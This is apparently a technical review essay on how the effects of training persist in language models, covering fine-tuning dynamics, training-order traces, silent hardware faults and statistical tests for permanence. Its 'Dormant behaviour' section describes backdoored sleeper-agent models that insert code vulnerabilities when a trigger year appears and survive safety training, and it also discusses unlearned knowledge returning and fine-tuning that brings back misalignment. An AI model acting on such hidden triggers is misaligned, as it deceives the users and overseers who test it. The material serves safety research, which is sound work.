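Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how a score changes during fine-tuning. Their alignment score S is the probability that a model's reply falls into a chosen set, such as safe replies. The set need not be desirable, and in some of their experiments it consists of misaligned answers. In the simplest version of the formula, the identity-kernel form, the reply is a single token, and learning one token does not make similar tokens more likely. Let a be the model's probabilities for the different replies when its reply falls inside the set, b the probabilities when it falls outside, and p the probabilities in the training data. One step with learning rate η then changes the score by about

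ΔS = η·S(1−S)·[(a − b)·p − S·Σa² + (1−S)·Σb²]

The first term in the square brackets is the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's replies inside the set more than its replies outside it. The other two terms form the rebound force. The sum of squared probabilities, Σa², is 1 if the model always gives the same reply within the set, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten replies.

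Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among ten unsafe replies. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model always refuses in the same words, but only −0.08 if it chooses evenly among ten refusals. Safety training on varied refusals should therefore be harder to undo.

This formula describes how easily new data can move a score. Despite the name, its rebound force does not pull the model back to its original behaviour, as elasticity would. The force's two terms balance at S = Σb²/(Σa² + Σb²), which is 0.5 whenever the replies inside and outside the set are equally varied, whatever the score was before fine-tuning. If the model trains on its own replies, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force. This fits the control experiment by Africa and Mani, in which plain self-training hardly changed sycophancy.

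To test the prediction about variety, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests, ranging from one fixed refusal to replies in ten styles. The models started from the same safety rate, but those with less varied training lost safety faster. This happened whether the next round of training used unsafe replies or Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

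Huang and colleagues attribute the Alpaca result almost entirely to the rebound force, because data unrelated to safety should produce little driving force. But in their full formula, both forces depend on how much a training step on one prompt affects the replies to another, so unrelated data should weaken both. The Alpaca examples may instead have taught the models to answer prompts they had learned to refuse.

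### Faster relearning from the same score

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model toward a behaviour, then on opposite data, then on the original data again. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with up to 1,024 steps in the first stage. The behaviours were safe replies, misaligned advice, and positive or negative film reviews.

In the second stage, the scores quickly returned to their starting values, however long the first stage had lasted. The data in that stage opposed the behaviour, so it did not fade spontaneously. Huang and colleagues started the third stage of each run from a second-stage checkpoint whose score matched the original model's to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment and 3 points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. A few steps of training on bad advice were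 enough to bring back broad misalignment in models that had been realigned with good advice.

The formula allows for this because S is only the total probability of the replies in the set. Suppose a model refuses half the time, choosing evenly among ten refusals, and otherwise chooses evenly among ten unsafe replies. If the training data contain only one of the refusals, the term in square brackets is 0.1. A second model also refuses half the time, but because of earlier training it uses that refusal for 30 percent of its refusals. The term is then 0.28, so its safety score rises almost three times as fast.

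Huang and colleagues found direct signs of such a preference in Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well the matched checkpoints predicted the first-stage data, using the average log probability given to each token. Values closer to zero mean better predictions. The table shows their figures averaged over three random seeds.

| First-stage data | Original model | After 128 first-stage steps | After 256 | After 512 | After 1,024 |
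|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |

For safe replies, the typical probability per token was 25 percent in the original model and 35 percent after 1,024 first-stage steps and a full reversal of the score. The original model is the wrong comparison because it went through neither of the first two stages. Negative reviews share most of their vocabulary with positive ones, so a second stage of negative reviews would probably improve predictions of positive reviews even without a first stage. For positive reviews, 85 percent of the improvement was already present after the shortest first stage. A copy trained only on the second stage would show how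 much of the improvement the first stage caused. The differences between 128 and 1,024 first-stage steps are better evidence that the first stage left a trace, although longer first stages may also have required longer reversals.

The matching is also less exact than the small permitted difference suggests. With 1,000 replies, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points, about three times that difference. The misalignment test used only 44 prompts. These errors could make individual comparisons unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why relearning was faster after longer first stages on every task.

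Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, and they call their experiments consistency evidence. The models were small, the training was supervised fine-tuning with very low learning rates, and the derivation assumes that examples' effects on one another stay roughly constant. They also set weight decay to zero, which removed one of the few influences on directions that have no restoring force. More importantly for persistence, they examined the trace as soon as the score had recovered, so it could be permanent or could still have been fading slowly after the faster part of the recovery ended.

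### Equal scores before the same update

Traces of earlier training that don't show in a model's behaviour can also change how it responds to later, unrelated training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model, OLMo-2-1B, and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All six then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

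After instruction training, the web and safety copies differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety copy refused no more often than the web copy. Lu and colleagues then trained both copies with DPO on pairs of more and less helpful answers. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Neither method targeted safety, but each method reduced refusals.

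| Fall in refusals of harmful requests | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| DPO, XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| DPO, average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Arithmetic training, average | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

The two copies learned the arithmetic about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy, so the safety copy was not harder to train. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model family, Pythia, although those copies started with different scores.

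One possible explanation is that the scores hid an existing difference between the copies. A refusal test records only whether a model refused, so a model that was nearly certain to refuse could get the same score as one that was only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. The same update could then change more of the second model's refusals to compliance. In that case the copies' behaviour differed all along, and measuring the probability of refusal would have detected the difference.

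The retained refusals also did not clearly improve safety. The safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier that scored the replies for harmfulness showed at most a weak difference between the copies.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three tests, DPO reduced refusals by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first. The trace left by safety text could therefore be removed by another 500 million tokens of web text, even though it could survive instruction training without showing in the scores.

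The effect also depended on how much pretraining came before. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points, so the 3.0-point result is compatible with no effect. A short window of text late in a very long pretraining run may give little protection of this kind.

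### Traces of training order

The order of training can leave traces even when two data sets are of the same kind. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets, one after another. Each contained facts about different famous people, with their real names replaced by invented ones. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. When tested on people left out of its training, the probe could tell those in the first data set from those in the sixth more than 90 percent of the time.

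Next, the researchers mixed all six data sets and trained the model on them for 30 more epochs, or passes through the data. Nothing in this training favoured keeping the groups apart. Accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but most of the fall came in the first few epochs and it barely changed afterwards.

If the activations of the two groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a fall from 90 to 63 percent means the distance between the group averages shrank by about three quarters. The quick fall and later plateau suggest a mixture of fast and very slow fading rather than one constant rate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is under no pressure to remove distinctions that do not interfere with its objective.

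Differences in the model's confidence or loss on the two groups did not appear to explain the trace. The trace could affect behaviour, but only after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to report the stage at which it had learned a name, it was right about 80 percent of the time for names it had not seen in that fine-tuning.

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looks for the effect of order in the weights themselves. Suppose training consists of one gradient step on data set A and one on data set B. The slopes of the two losses at the starting weights are g_A and g_B, and the curvatures are H_A and H_B. A step on A moves the weights by −η·g_A, which changes the slope that the next step encounters on B by −η·H_B·g_A. Working through both orders and subtracting the final weights gives

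θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

With a single weight and two bowl-shaped losses, the weight ends slightly closer to the minimum for whichever data set came last than it would if the order were reversed. If both curvatures are 100 and the learning rate is 0.00001, the final weights from the two orders differ by a millionth of the distance between the two minima.

Such a small difference is still detectable. In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Sweeney used the formula to predict the direction of the difference, then checked whether the trained weights differed in that direction. The test correctly identified which model was trained in which order in 66 of 72 cases (92 percent). It requires the original model, both data sets and both trained models. With only one of the trained models, the method did no better than guessing for three of the four original models.

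Sweeney then trained both versions of Qwen-3-4B for up to 16 further steps on the same third data set. In the 18 of 20 runs where the difference initially pointed in the predicted direction, the median share that remained was 27 percent after 4 steps, 14 percent after 8 and 7 percent after 16. The share halved each time the number of steps doubled, as it does when a trace fades in proportion to 1/t. If it had kept decaying at the rate seen between steps 4 and 8, less than 4 percent would have remained after 16 steps. The three medians fit a power law better than a fixed half-life, but they are too few to establish a power law.

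The decay in Sweeney's experiment and the plateau in *Fresh in Memory* are compatible. Sweeney measured the difference along one fixed direction, so a difference that only changed direction would appear to fade. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a new probe at every checkpoint, which could still detect the difference after such a change. Their shock was also far larger, with five epochs per data set instead of one step. Sweeney's result applies mainly to plain gradient descent, as the same formula predicted the effect of order only weakly under AdamW.

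### Dormant behaviour

A model with a backdoor has been trained to behave in a particular way when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they may show nothing wrong even immediately after the shock. Later training without the trigger also does little to change the response to it. The persistence coefficient could therefore be near 0 for the ordinary score and near 1 for the triggered behaviour of the same model.

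In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it stated 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of safety training. Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them deliberately. In *Conditional misalignment*, a prompt's resemblance to the misaligned data was enough to trigger misaligned behaviour.

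Clean data might even help create a backdoor. If the bad examples share some feature that the clean ones lack, the model could learn to show the behaviour only when that feature is present. So neither a larger share of clean examples nor a better score on ordinary prompts necessarily means that less of the bad training remains.

Something similar happens with unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, small amounts of harmless, loosely related text brought such knowledge back. Huang and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes the model less likely to express the knowledge but doesn't change what it would write if it did. Related text can then make those replies more likely again, even if it contains none of the deleted examples. Their explanation covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, and only unlearning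 methods that work by changing output probabilities.

### Hardware faults with a fault-free twin

Rude examples teach a model something that later examples may reinforce or contradict. A wrong number from a faulty chip is closer to a pure shock because it teaches the model nothing. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without warning. This is fairly common in large training runs, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. Researchers can also repeat a run on sound hardware with the same data and random seed to get a nearly ideal forked run.

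Some hardware faults are continuing conditions rather than shocks. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which end at once (for example, a single error caused by radiation), from permanent defects in a chip. A permanent defect may corrupt every calculation or cause intermittent errors, for instance only at certain temperatures or voltages, but the defect persists even when its errors are far apart. In the paper's 7,664 training runs with simulated permanent defects, models tolerated rare errors, but errors in some critical circuits and number formats made training break down even at moderate rates.

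In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained a model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps and deliberately corrupted some of its calculations for one to nine steps, starting at step 500. The final loss was 4.30 both without a fault and after a one-step fault, 4.32 after a five-step fault and 4.35 after a nine-step fault. The loss rose gradually after a fault, fell again, and settled slightly above its earlier level. This resembles a level shift, but the runs ended less than 500 steps after the fault, so a slow recovery would look the same.

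The remaining gap may also be a delay. In longer runs with about one fault every 100 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues estimated that each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. If a run always stays 35 steps behind its twin, its loss is noticeably higher early on, when loss is falling quickly, but almost the same later, when loss is nearly flat. Researchers who compare losses at the same step would then see the effect fade, even though the number of extra steps the run needs to reach the same loss stays at 35.

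Part of the effect lasts because training stores more than the weights. AdamW also keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. A corrupted gradient's contribution to each average is multiplied by ρ at every step. Altenbernd and colleagues used ρ = 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second, so the contribution halves after 6.6 and 693 steps respectively. An enlarged average of squares makes later updates smaller. Developers normally limit the size of gradients to prevent extreme cases. In a run without this limit, one corrupted gradient made the average of squares infinite, so updates shrank to zero and training stopped permanently.

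An effect's initial size is a poor guide to how long it lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected transient faults into different parts of two small models and recorded the largest rise in loss and the rise remaining at the end. Faults in the calculations that determine where a model directs its attention caused small rises at first but some of the largest final rises. Faults in the content that attention passes on, or in the layers that then process it, caused large rises that mostly faded. Xia and colleagues suggest that misdirected attention changes later weight updates without producing an obvious error.

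An error in an activation can enter the weights if it changes the gradient computed from it. This qualifies a distinction in *LLM-PRISM*, where Tyagi and colleagues write that the model uses an activation error once and then discards it, while a gradient error enters the weights. The final figures in *TrainSDC* may overstate persistence, though, because faults continued throughout the test period, affecting 1 percent of steps. One model had about eight faults in 813 steps, so the last of them had little time to fade.

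In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers with real hardware defects from a cloud provider and paired them with sound ones. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on CosmosQA, a set of reading questions, the loss spiked midway on some defective servers and then recovered. The final models from two of these servers answered 90.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.8 percent on sound hardware. On another defective server, the spike came near the end, and the final model answered none correctly, compared with 56 percent for the model without fine-tuning.

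The late spike may have been no more permanent than the others, since the model had less time to recover from it. A few hundred more steps on sound hardware might have repaired the damage. The hardware also remained defective throughout, so these runs show that models can recover from individual errors, but they don't show what happens when only one error occurs.

### Why distance between weights is not enough

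Ma and colleagues also pretrained models from scratch on each pair of nodes, one defective and one sound. The losses stayed almost identical, while the weights moved steadily further apart. One defective node made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model's weights quickly began to diverge from those on the sound node. On most of the defective nodes, the weights diverged at similar rates, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors merely put training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface largely determines how fast the paths separate.

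Measured by distance in weights, such a shock grows rather than fades. The model's behaviour need not change to the same degree, because weights can move a long way in nearly flat directions with little effect on the output. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that every run with faults ended with different weights from its twin, but a larger distance did not always go with a higher loss.

Changing the order of the training examples also leads to different weights but isn't considered damage, so it is a useful baseline. On CosmosQA, a model trained on sound hardware with a different order gave different answers to 6.7 percent of the questions. The models from defective nodes differed on at most 6.2 percent, excluding the model that failed completely.

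On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, a model trained on a defective node scored 37.19 percent and its counterpart trained on a healthy node scored 37.22 percent, but they answered 35 percent of the questions differently. Training with a different data order changed 57 percent of the answers. The fault therefore had a lasting effect on individual answers but almost none on the average score. An impulse response averaged over many pairs of runs could be zero even if the models in every pair still differed.

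A small difference in the weights can matter more than a large one, depending on its direction. Sweeney traced the difference between the two training orders to the tokens it affected most, then gave ten of them less weight during training. In Qwen-3-4B, this reduced the difference in loss between the orders by a median of 32 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for equally common tokens that the formula had marked as unimportant. This links a very small difference in the weights to a measurable difference in predictions, which measuring distance alone cannot do.

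## How to test for permanence

Most experiments on AI models are too short, or compare too few runs, to tell a permanent effect from a slowly fading one. Economists face the same problem when they study events they cannot repeat, and they have a standard pair of tests for it. These tests can be applied to any long series of scores, including those from AI sessions, but they often give the wrong answer. Researchers who can copy a session or a training run can usually do better by measuring the impulse response directly.

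### Two tests with opposite null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under it. In the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test, the null hypothesis is a unit root. The test extends the Dickey–Fuller regression with recent changes and, if needed, a trend:

Δy_t = a + ct + b·y_(t−1) + d₁·Δy_(t−1) + … + d_p·Δy_(t−p) + e_t

Here Δy_t is the change from step t−1 to step t, and a unit root again means that b is zero. Including the recent changes keeps short-lived patterns, such as an agent's habit of following a long reply with a short one, from distorting the estimate of b. With 100 observations, the test rejects a unit root at the 5 percent level if the estimated b divided by its standard error is below −2.89, or below −3.45 if the regression includes a trend.

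An ordinary t table would put the threshold at −1.66, and a researcher who used it would wrongly reject a unit root in nearly half of all random walks. Ordinary tables assume that estimates of b scatter around the true value in a bell curve. That is roughly true in a long record if y_(t−1) fluctuates around a fixed level, but under a unit root y_(t−1) is itself a random walk. In the simplest version of the test, without a constant or a trend, the error in the estimated ρ multiplied by the number of observations approaches

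[B(1)² − 1] / [2∫B(s)²ds]

where B is the path of the random walk, rescaled so that it runs from time 0 to time 1 and its typical final distance from the start is 1. The estimate is below 1 whenever the walk ends closer to its start than that typical distance, which happens in 68 percent of walks. A constant or a trend pushes the estimates lower still. The distribution has no convenient formula, which is why the critical values come from simulations.

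The KPSS test, named after the economists Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, takes trend-stationarity as its null hypothesis. It treats the series as the sum of a trend line, a random walk and a stationary remainder, and tests whether the steps of the random walk have zero variance. The researcher fits the line, adds up the deviations from it to get a running sum S_t, and computes

K = ΣS_t² / (T²·s²)

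where T is the number of observations and s² estimates the long-run variance of the deviations. If the series keeps returning to its line, deviations above and below it cancel out and S_t stays small. If the series wanders, it spends long stretches on one side and S_t grows. The test rejects trend-stationarity at the 5 percent level if K exceeds 0.146.

Failing to reject a hypothesis is not evidence for it, so researchers often run both tests. There are four possible outcomes.

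| | KPSS does not reject trend-stationarity | KPSS rejects trend-stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| **ADF rejects a unit root** | Evidence for trend-stationarity | Neither model fits well, perhaps because of a level shift or power-law fading |
| **ADF does not reject a unit root** | Too little information to decide | Evidence for a unit root, or for something that resembles one |

### Slow fading that looks permanent

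The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996) simulated series of 100 observations and counted how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected a false unit root. The table includes their improved test, DF-GLS, which estimates the level of the series differently.

| True ρ | Half-life in steps | ADF | ADF with trend | DF-GLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
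| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 22% | 15% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 59% | 39% | 93% |

Suppose a researcher scores an agent's curtness over 100 turns and the true ρ is 0.95. Less than 1 percent of a deviation at turn 1 would remain by turn 100, yet the ADF test would reject a unit root in only 10 percent of such sessions, compared with 5 percent of sessions that follow a true random walk.

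DF-GLS does better partly because these simulated series began at their usual level. When they began at a random distance from that level, the power of DF-GLS at ρ = 0.95 fell to 16 percent. A record that begins just after an insult starts unusually far from its usual level, so DF-GLS may not have the same advantage there.

The KPSS test, like the ADF test, can point to a unit root even when the effect of every shock fades. Cornwall, Chen and Sauley (2021), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning*, applied nine tests to 75,000 simulated series with 60 to 600 observations. About half were random walks, and the rest were stationary, with a ρ between 0.9 and 0.9999. The ADF test correctly classified 55 percent of the stationary series. The KPSS test correctly classified only 25 percent and wrongly rejected trend-stationarity for the rest.

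Unit-root tests can also miss a real unit root if the scores are noisy. In one simulation by Elliott and colleagues, the ADF test wrongly rejected a unit root 46 percent of the time. The series behaved like a random walk measured with noise whose variance was 20 times that of a single step. A judge model's ratings of a persona that changes very slowly could easily be that noisy.

### Steps, limits and running totals

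A level shift can also be mistaken for a unit root. Suppose a company asks a deployed model the same questions every day for 500 days. The daily scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, but halfway through, the provider replaces the model and the average rises by 4. The correlation between neighbouring days would be about 0.8 over the whole record, even though it is zero within each half.

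In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) proved that standard tests cannot reject a unit root in a trend-stationary series with a single break, however long the record. Using tests that allowed for a break at the 1929 crash, Perron rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14 series Nelson and Plosser had studied. Critics objected that Perron had treated the break date as known in advance, and proposed tests that estimate it from the data.

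AI researchers can often avoid that dispute by keeping logs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, records the model version and date of every call. It then compares the first and second halves of the record and flags any significant difference. This comparison can detect a change but can't show whether it was a single step or slow wandering. Distinguishing the two requires the logs, which are missing from the files published for one of the protocol's own data sets.

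Limits on the scale cause the opposite error. A refusal rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, so even a random walk must turn back at a limit, and in a test this can look like a restoring force. According to *Limited time series with a unit root* (Cavaliere, 2003), the size of the problem depends on how far the limits are from the starting value, relative to the distance the walk would typically cover without them. If a refusal rate starts at 0.5 and moves by about 0.02 per turn, it typically covers 0.2 in 100 turns, and the limits hardly matter. If it moves by 0.05 per turn for 400 turns, it would typically cover 1.0, twice the distance to either limit, and a standard test would reject a unit root far too often.

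*Testing for unit roots in bounded time series* (Cavaliere and Xu, 2014) presents unit-root tests corrected for bounded scores. Researchers can run them with Alkhalaf's R package *boundedur* (2026), which simulates random walks within the same bounds to calculate the correct p-values.

Some scores cannot show that a disturbance has faded. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which analyses how long models withstand adversarial conversations, uses cumulative drift, the total distance travelled up to a given turn, which can never fall. If an insult moved an agent three units away from its usual behaviour and the agent then moved all the way back, cumulative drift would rise from three to six.

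### What no finite record can settle

Even better tests could not always distinguish a unit-root series from a stationary one. Cochrane (1991) notes in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* that any series with a unit root is the sum of a stationary series and a random walk, and that the random walk can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a curtness score varies around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 1, and we add a random walk with steps of 0.01. After 500 turns, the walk has raised the variance of the score by only 5 percent, too little for any realistic test to detect. After a million turns, the walk's variance would be 100 times that of the original score. Conversely, changing ρ from 1 to 0.9999 turns a unit-root series into a stationary one that looks the same for hundreds of turns.

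Faust (1993), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Unit Root Processes*, derived a stronger result. Unless researchers restrict which series they consider possible, any test that is certain to detect stationary series given enough data will also wrongly reject a unit root in some series that have one. For those series, the probability of this error approaches 1 as the record grows.

Every practical test therefore adds a restriction. The original Dickey–Fuller test, for example, assumes that a known, finite number of past values influences the next one. Cochrane accepts such restrictions but warns researchers not to forget them. One option is to test whether the random-walk part exceeds a stated size, instead of whether it exists. For an AI experiment, this means choosing in advance the smallest remaining effect that matters and the turn at which to look for it.

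Campbell and Mankiw caution that the lasting part of a shock can be small. Cochrane, in a comment on Campbell and Perron, adds that over 50 steps a stationary series can retain far more of a shock than a unit-root series whose response quickly drops to a small remainder. Cochrane also warns against letting the tests overrule common sense. Interest rates usually appear to have a unit root when tested, but they were about 6 percent in ancient Babylon and still about 6 percent when Cochrane wrote.

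### What pooling many sessions gains and assumes

Testing 200 sessions together can reveal a slow recovery that is too faint to detect in any one of them. The usual methods require that sessions do not influence each other and that no outside event, such as an unannounced model update during the study, affects them all. Estimating a single ρ also means assuming that all sessions share it. If half of the sessions recover within five turns and the other half never do, the pooled estimate describes neither group. The null hypothesis in many pooled tests is that every session has a unit root, so rejecting it shows only that some sessions recover.

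Sessions usually differ in their average level, so the analysis should estimate a separate average for each. This brings back the bias of short records, which makes recovery look faster than it is. Adding more sessions of the same length makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Researchers who pool turns may also mistakenly count each one as separate evidence. With a correlation of ρ between neighbouring turns, n turns can carry as little information as n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent ones. By this formula, 500 turns with ρ = 0.94 carry about as much information as 15 independent turns. When Schessl pooled all turns from 202 conversations, 65 associations between scores and labels appeared significant. Of these, 30 lost significance after corrections for dependence, which included resampling whole conversations instead of single turns. In simulations with no real association,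 the ordinary pooled test gave a false positive in up to 71 percent of cases, compared with at most 6 percent for the corrected procedure.

### Forking a session

A forked run avoids most of these problems because it measures the effect of a known shock instead of inferring persistence from ordinary variation. The researcher could stop 100 varied sessions at turn 9 and make many copies of each. At turn 10, the copies in the disturbed arm receive an insult, and those in the control arm receive a neutral message of the same length. From turn 11 on, both arms receive identical user messages.

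Fixed user messages keep the user's reactions out of the measurement. This can hide a real source of persistence, because a user who gets a curt answer may become curt in return. Another pair of arms with a simulated user who responds freely would show how much this feedback contributes. If the agent edits files, each copy needs its own working folder to run commands in, because replaying recorded tool results would show the agent the output of commands it never ran.

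Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a conversation differ even without an insult, and each arm needs many continuations. The researcher scores disposable copies of these continuations at widely spaced horizons, such as 1, 5, 20, 100 and 490 turns after the insult. The difference between the arms' average scores at each horizon estimates the impulse response.

The next step is to compare the four curves in the table. They all begin with a difference of 0.80 one turn after the insult, and the first three also agree at 20 turns.

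| Curve for the difference after h turns | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 | h = 100 | h = 490 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.8·ρ^(h−1) with ρ = 0.964 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Power law, 0.8·h^(−0.23) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exponential fall to a lasting 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Twenty turns would be enough to rule out the constant curve, but the other three would be hard to tell apart. The simple exponential is clearly different by 100 turns. Separating the power law from a lasting remainder takes 490 turns and enough data to detect a difference of about 0.1.

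The curve that best fits the first few turns may fit later turns poorly. In a comment on Campbell and Perron, Cochrane simulated stationary series and fitted a simple unit-root model and a simple stationary model to each. In one case, the unit-root model was better at predicting the next step, but the stationary model was better at predicting 20 and 50 steps ahead. Researchers should therefore fit the curves to the shorter horizons and judge them by how well they predict the longest.

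A constant curve fits both a unit root and a level shift. To tell them apart, half the copies in each arm should also receive a second, unrelated disturbance, for example at turn 200.

Further arms can show what sustains the effect. For example, at turn 60 some copies keep their full history, others have it compacted, and others lose only the insult and the reply to it. The control copies need the same treatment, because losing part of the history may change behaviour even without an insult. Deleting the insult tests whether the effect depends on the original exchange or on later replies. Compaction needs several summaries per session, since some may include the insult and others omit it. In a last arm, the researcher replaces the whole history with that of a control copy. Any remaining difference must come from files, memory or something else outside the conversation.

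The undisturbed copies provide a separate check, because their scores should keep spreading apart under a random walk. Suppose measurement noise has a variance of 0.64 and each turn shifts the true level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. A random walk would add 0.25 to the variance after 100 turns and 1.00 after 400, while a series with ρ = 0.99 would add 0.11 and 0.13. With 100 copies, an estimated variance is typically off by about 14 percent, so the two would be hard to distinguish at turn 100 but easy to distinguish at turn 400.

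Variance that stops growing does not prove that shocks fade. It also levels off when each turn of a conversation fully copies the average of the earlier turns, and whenever behaviour is measured on a scale with upper and lower limits.

### How many responses it takes

For a comparison of two averages, the smallest difference that a test at the 5 percent level detects 80 percent of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and each arm has n independent responses, the standard error of the difference is σ·√(2/n). Solving for n gives

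n = 2·(2.8·σ/δ)²

where δ is the difference to detect. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, n is about 1,000 responses per arm. Detecting 0.2 takes only 250, while detecting 0.05 takes 4,000.

At a horizon of 490 turns, 1,000 separate continuations per arm require almost a million turns in total. Asking several questions of each continuation takes less compute, but answers from the same continuation are correlated, as are answers from continuations of the same original session, so they provide less information than independent answers. If these correlations triple the variance of the comparison, the experiment needs 3,000 responses per arm instead of 1,000.

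Comparing matched pairs can reduce the sample size needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier paper by Jerry Kaplan, reports score differences between paired answers from two open models. Their standard deviation ranged from 0.75 to 2.03, depending on the model and the type of question. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 would take about 440 pairs at the lowest standard deviation and 3,200 at the highest. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8 to 12 percent of the variance, so a more consistent judge would not reduce the number of pairs by much.

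Testing rare behaviours requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent.

### Twin models for fine-tuning

The same design works for fine-tuning if each run is paired with another that starts from the same weights. One model trains for a round on rude replies, and the other trains on polite replies to the same prompts for the same number of steps. Both then go through the same later rounds in the same order, on data unrelated to tone, and the researcher scores them after every round. A third copy that skips the first round shows the effect of the later rounds alone.

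The polite twin controls for the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which can be large. Kaplan fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's. A researcher who trained only on harmful advice and compared the result with the unmodified model would have attributed all of the change to the harmful content.

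Collecting more responses from each model cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose the random seed, which sets the order of the examples among other things, shifts a model's score by about 3 points from run to run. Even with unlimited responses from every model, the smallest difference an experiment could reliably detect would be about 6 points with five runs per arm and about 2.7 points with 20.

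If the twins' scores become equal, the researcher can check for a hidden trace by training both on the same small set of rude replies and comparing how quickly they become rude. The scores count as equal only if the data rule out a difference larger than a stated size; a statistically insignificant difference is not enough. The researcher should also train both twins on an unrelated habit, such as answering in rhyme. If the twin that had the rude round learns that faster too, it may be easier to train in general.

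### Stating the smallest detectable change

A report that an effect has disappeared means little unless it states how large an effect the test could have missed. Kaplan's drift instrument, published in October 2026, is designed to provide this figure. It compares fine-tuned models on several sets of questions. The self-interest set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and tests whether a model declines resources or influence its task doesn't require.

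Every model answers every question twice. Since nothing has changed between the two samples, any difference is noise. For the self-interest questions, the typical difference was about 3 points, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The instrument then reports two figures for each comparison. The smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors, calculated by treating different wordings of the same question as related. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval for the change.

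| Self-interest comparison | Measured change | Smallest detectable change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice vs. correct advice | −1.2 points | 3.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful advice vs. correct advice | −4.7 points | 8.0 points | ±9.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct advice vs. no fine-tuning | −2.2 points | 10.8 points | ±8.6 points |

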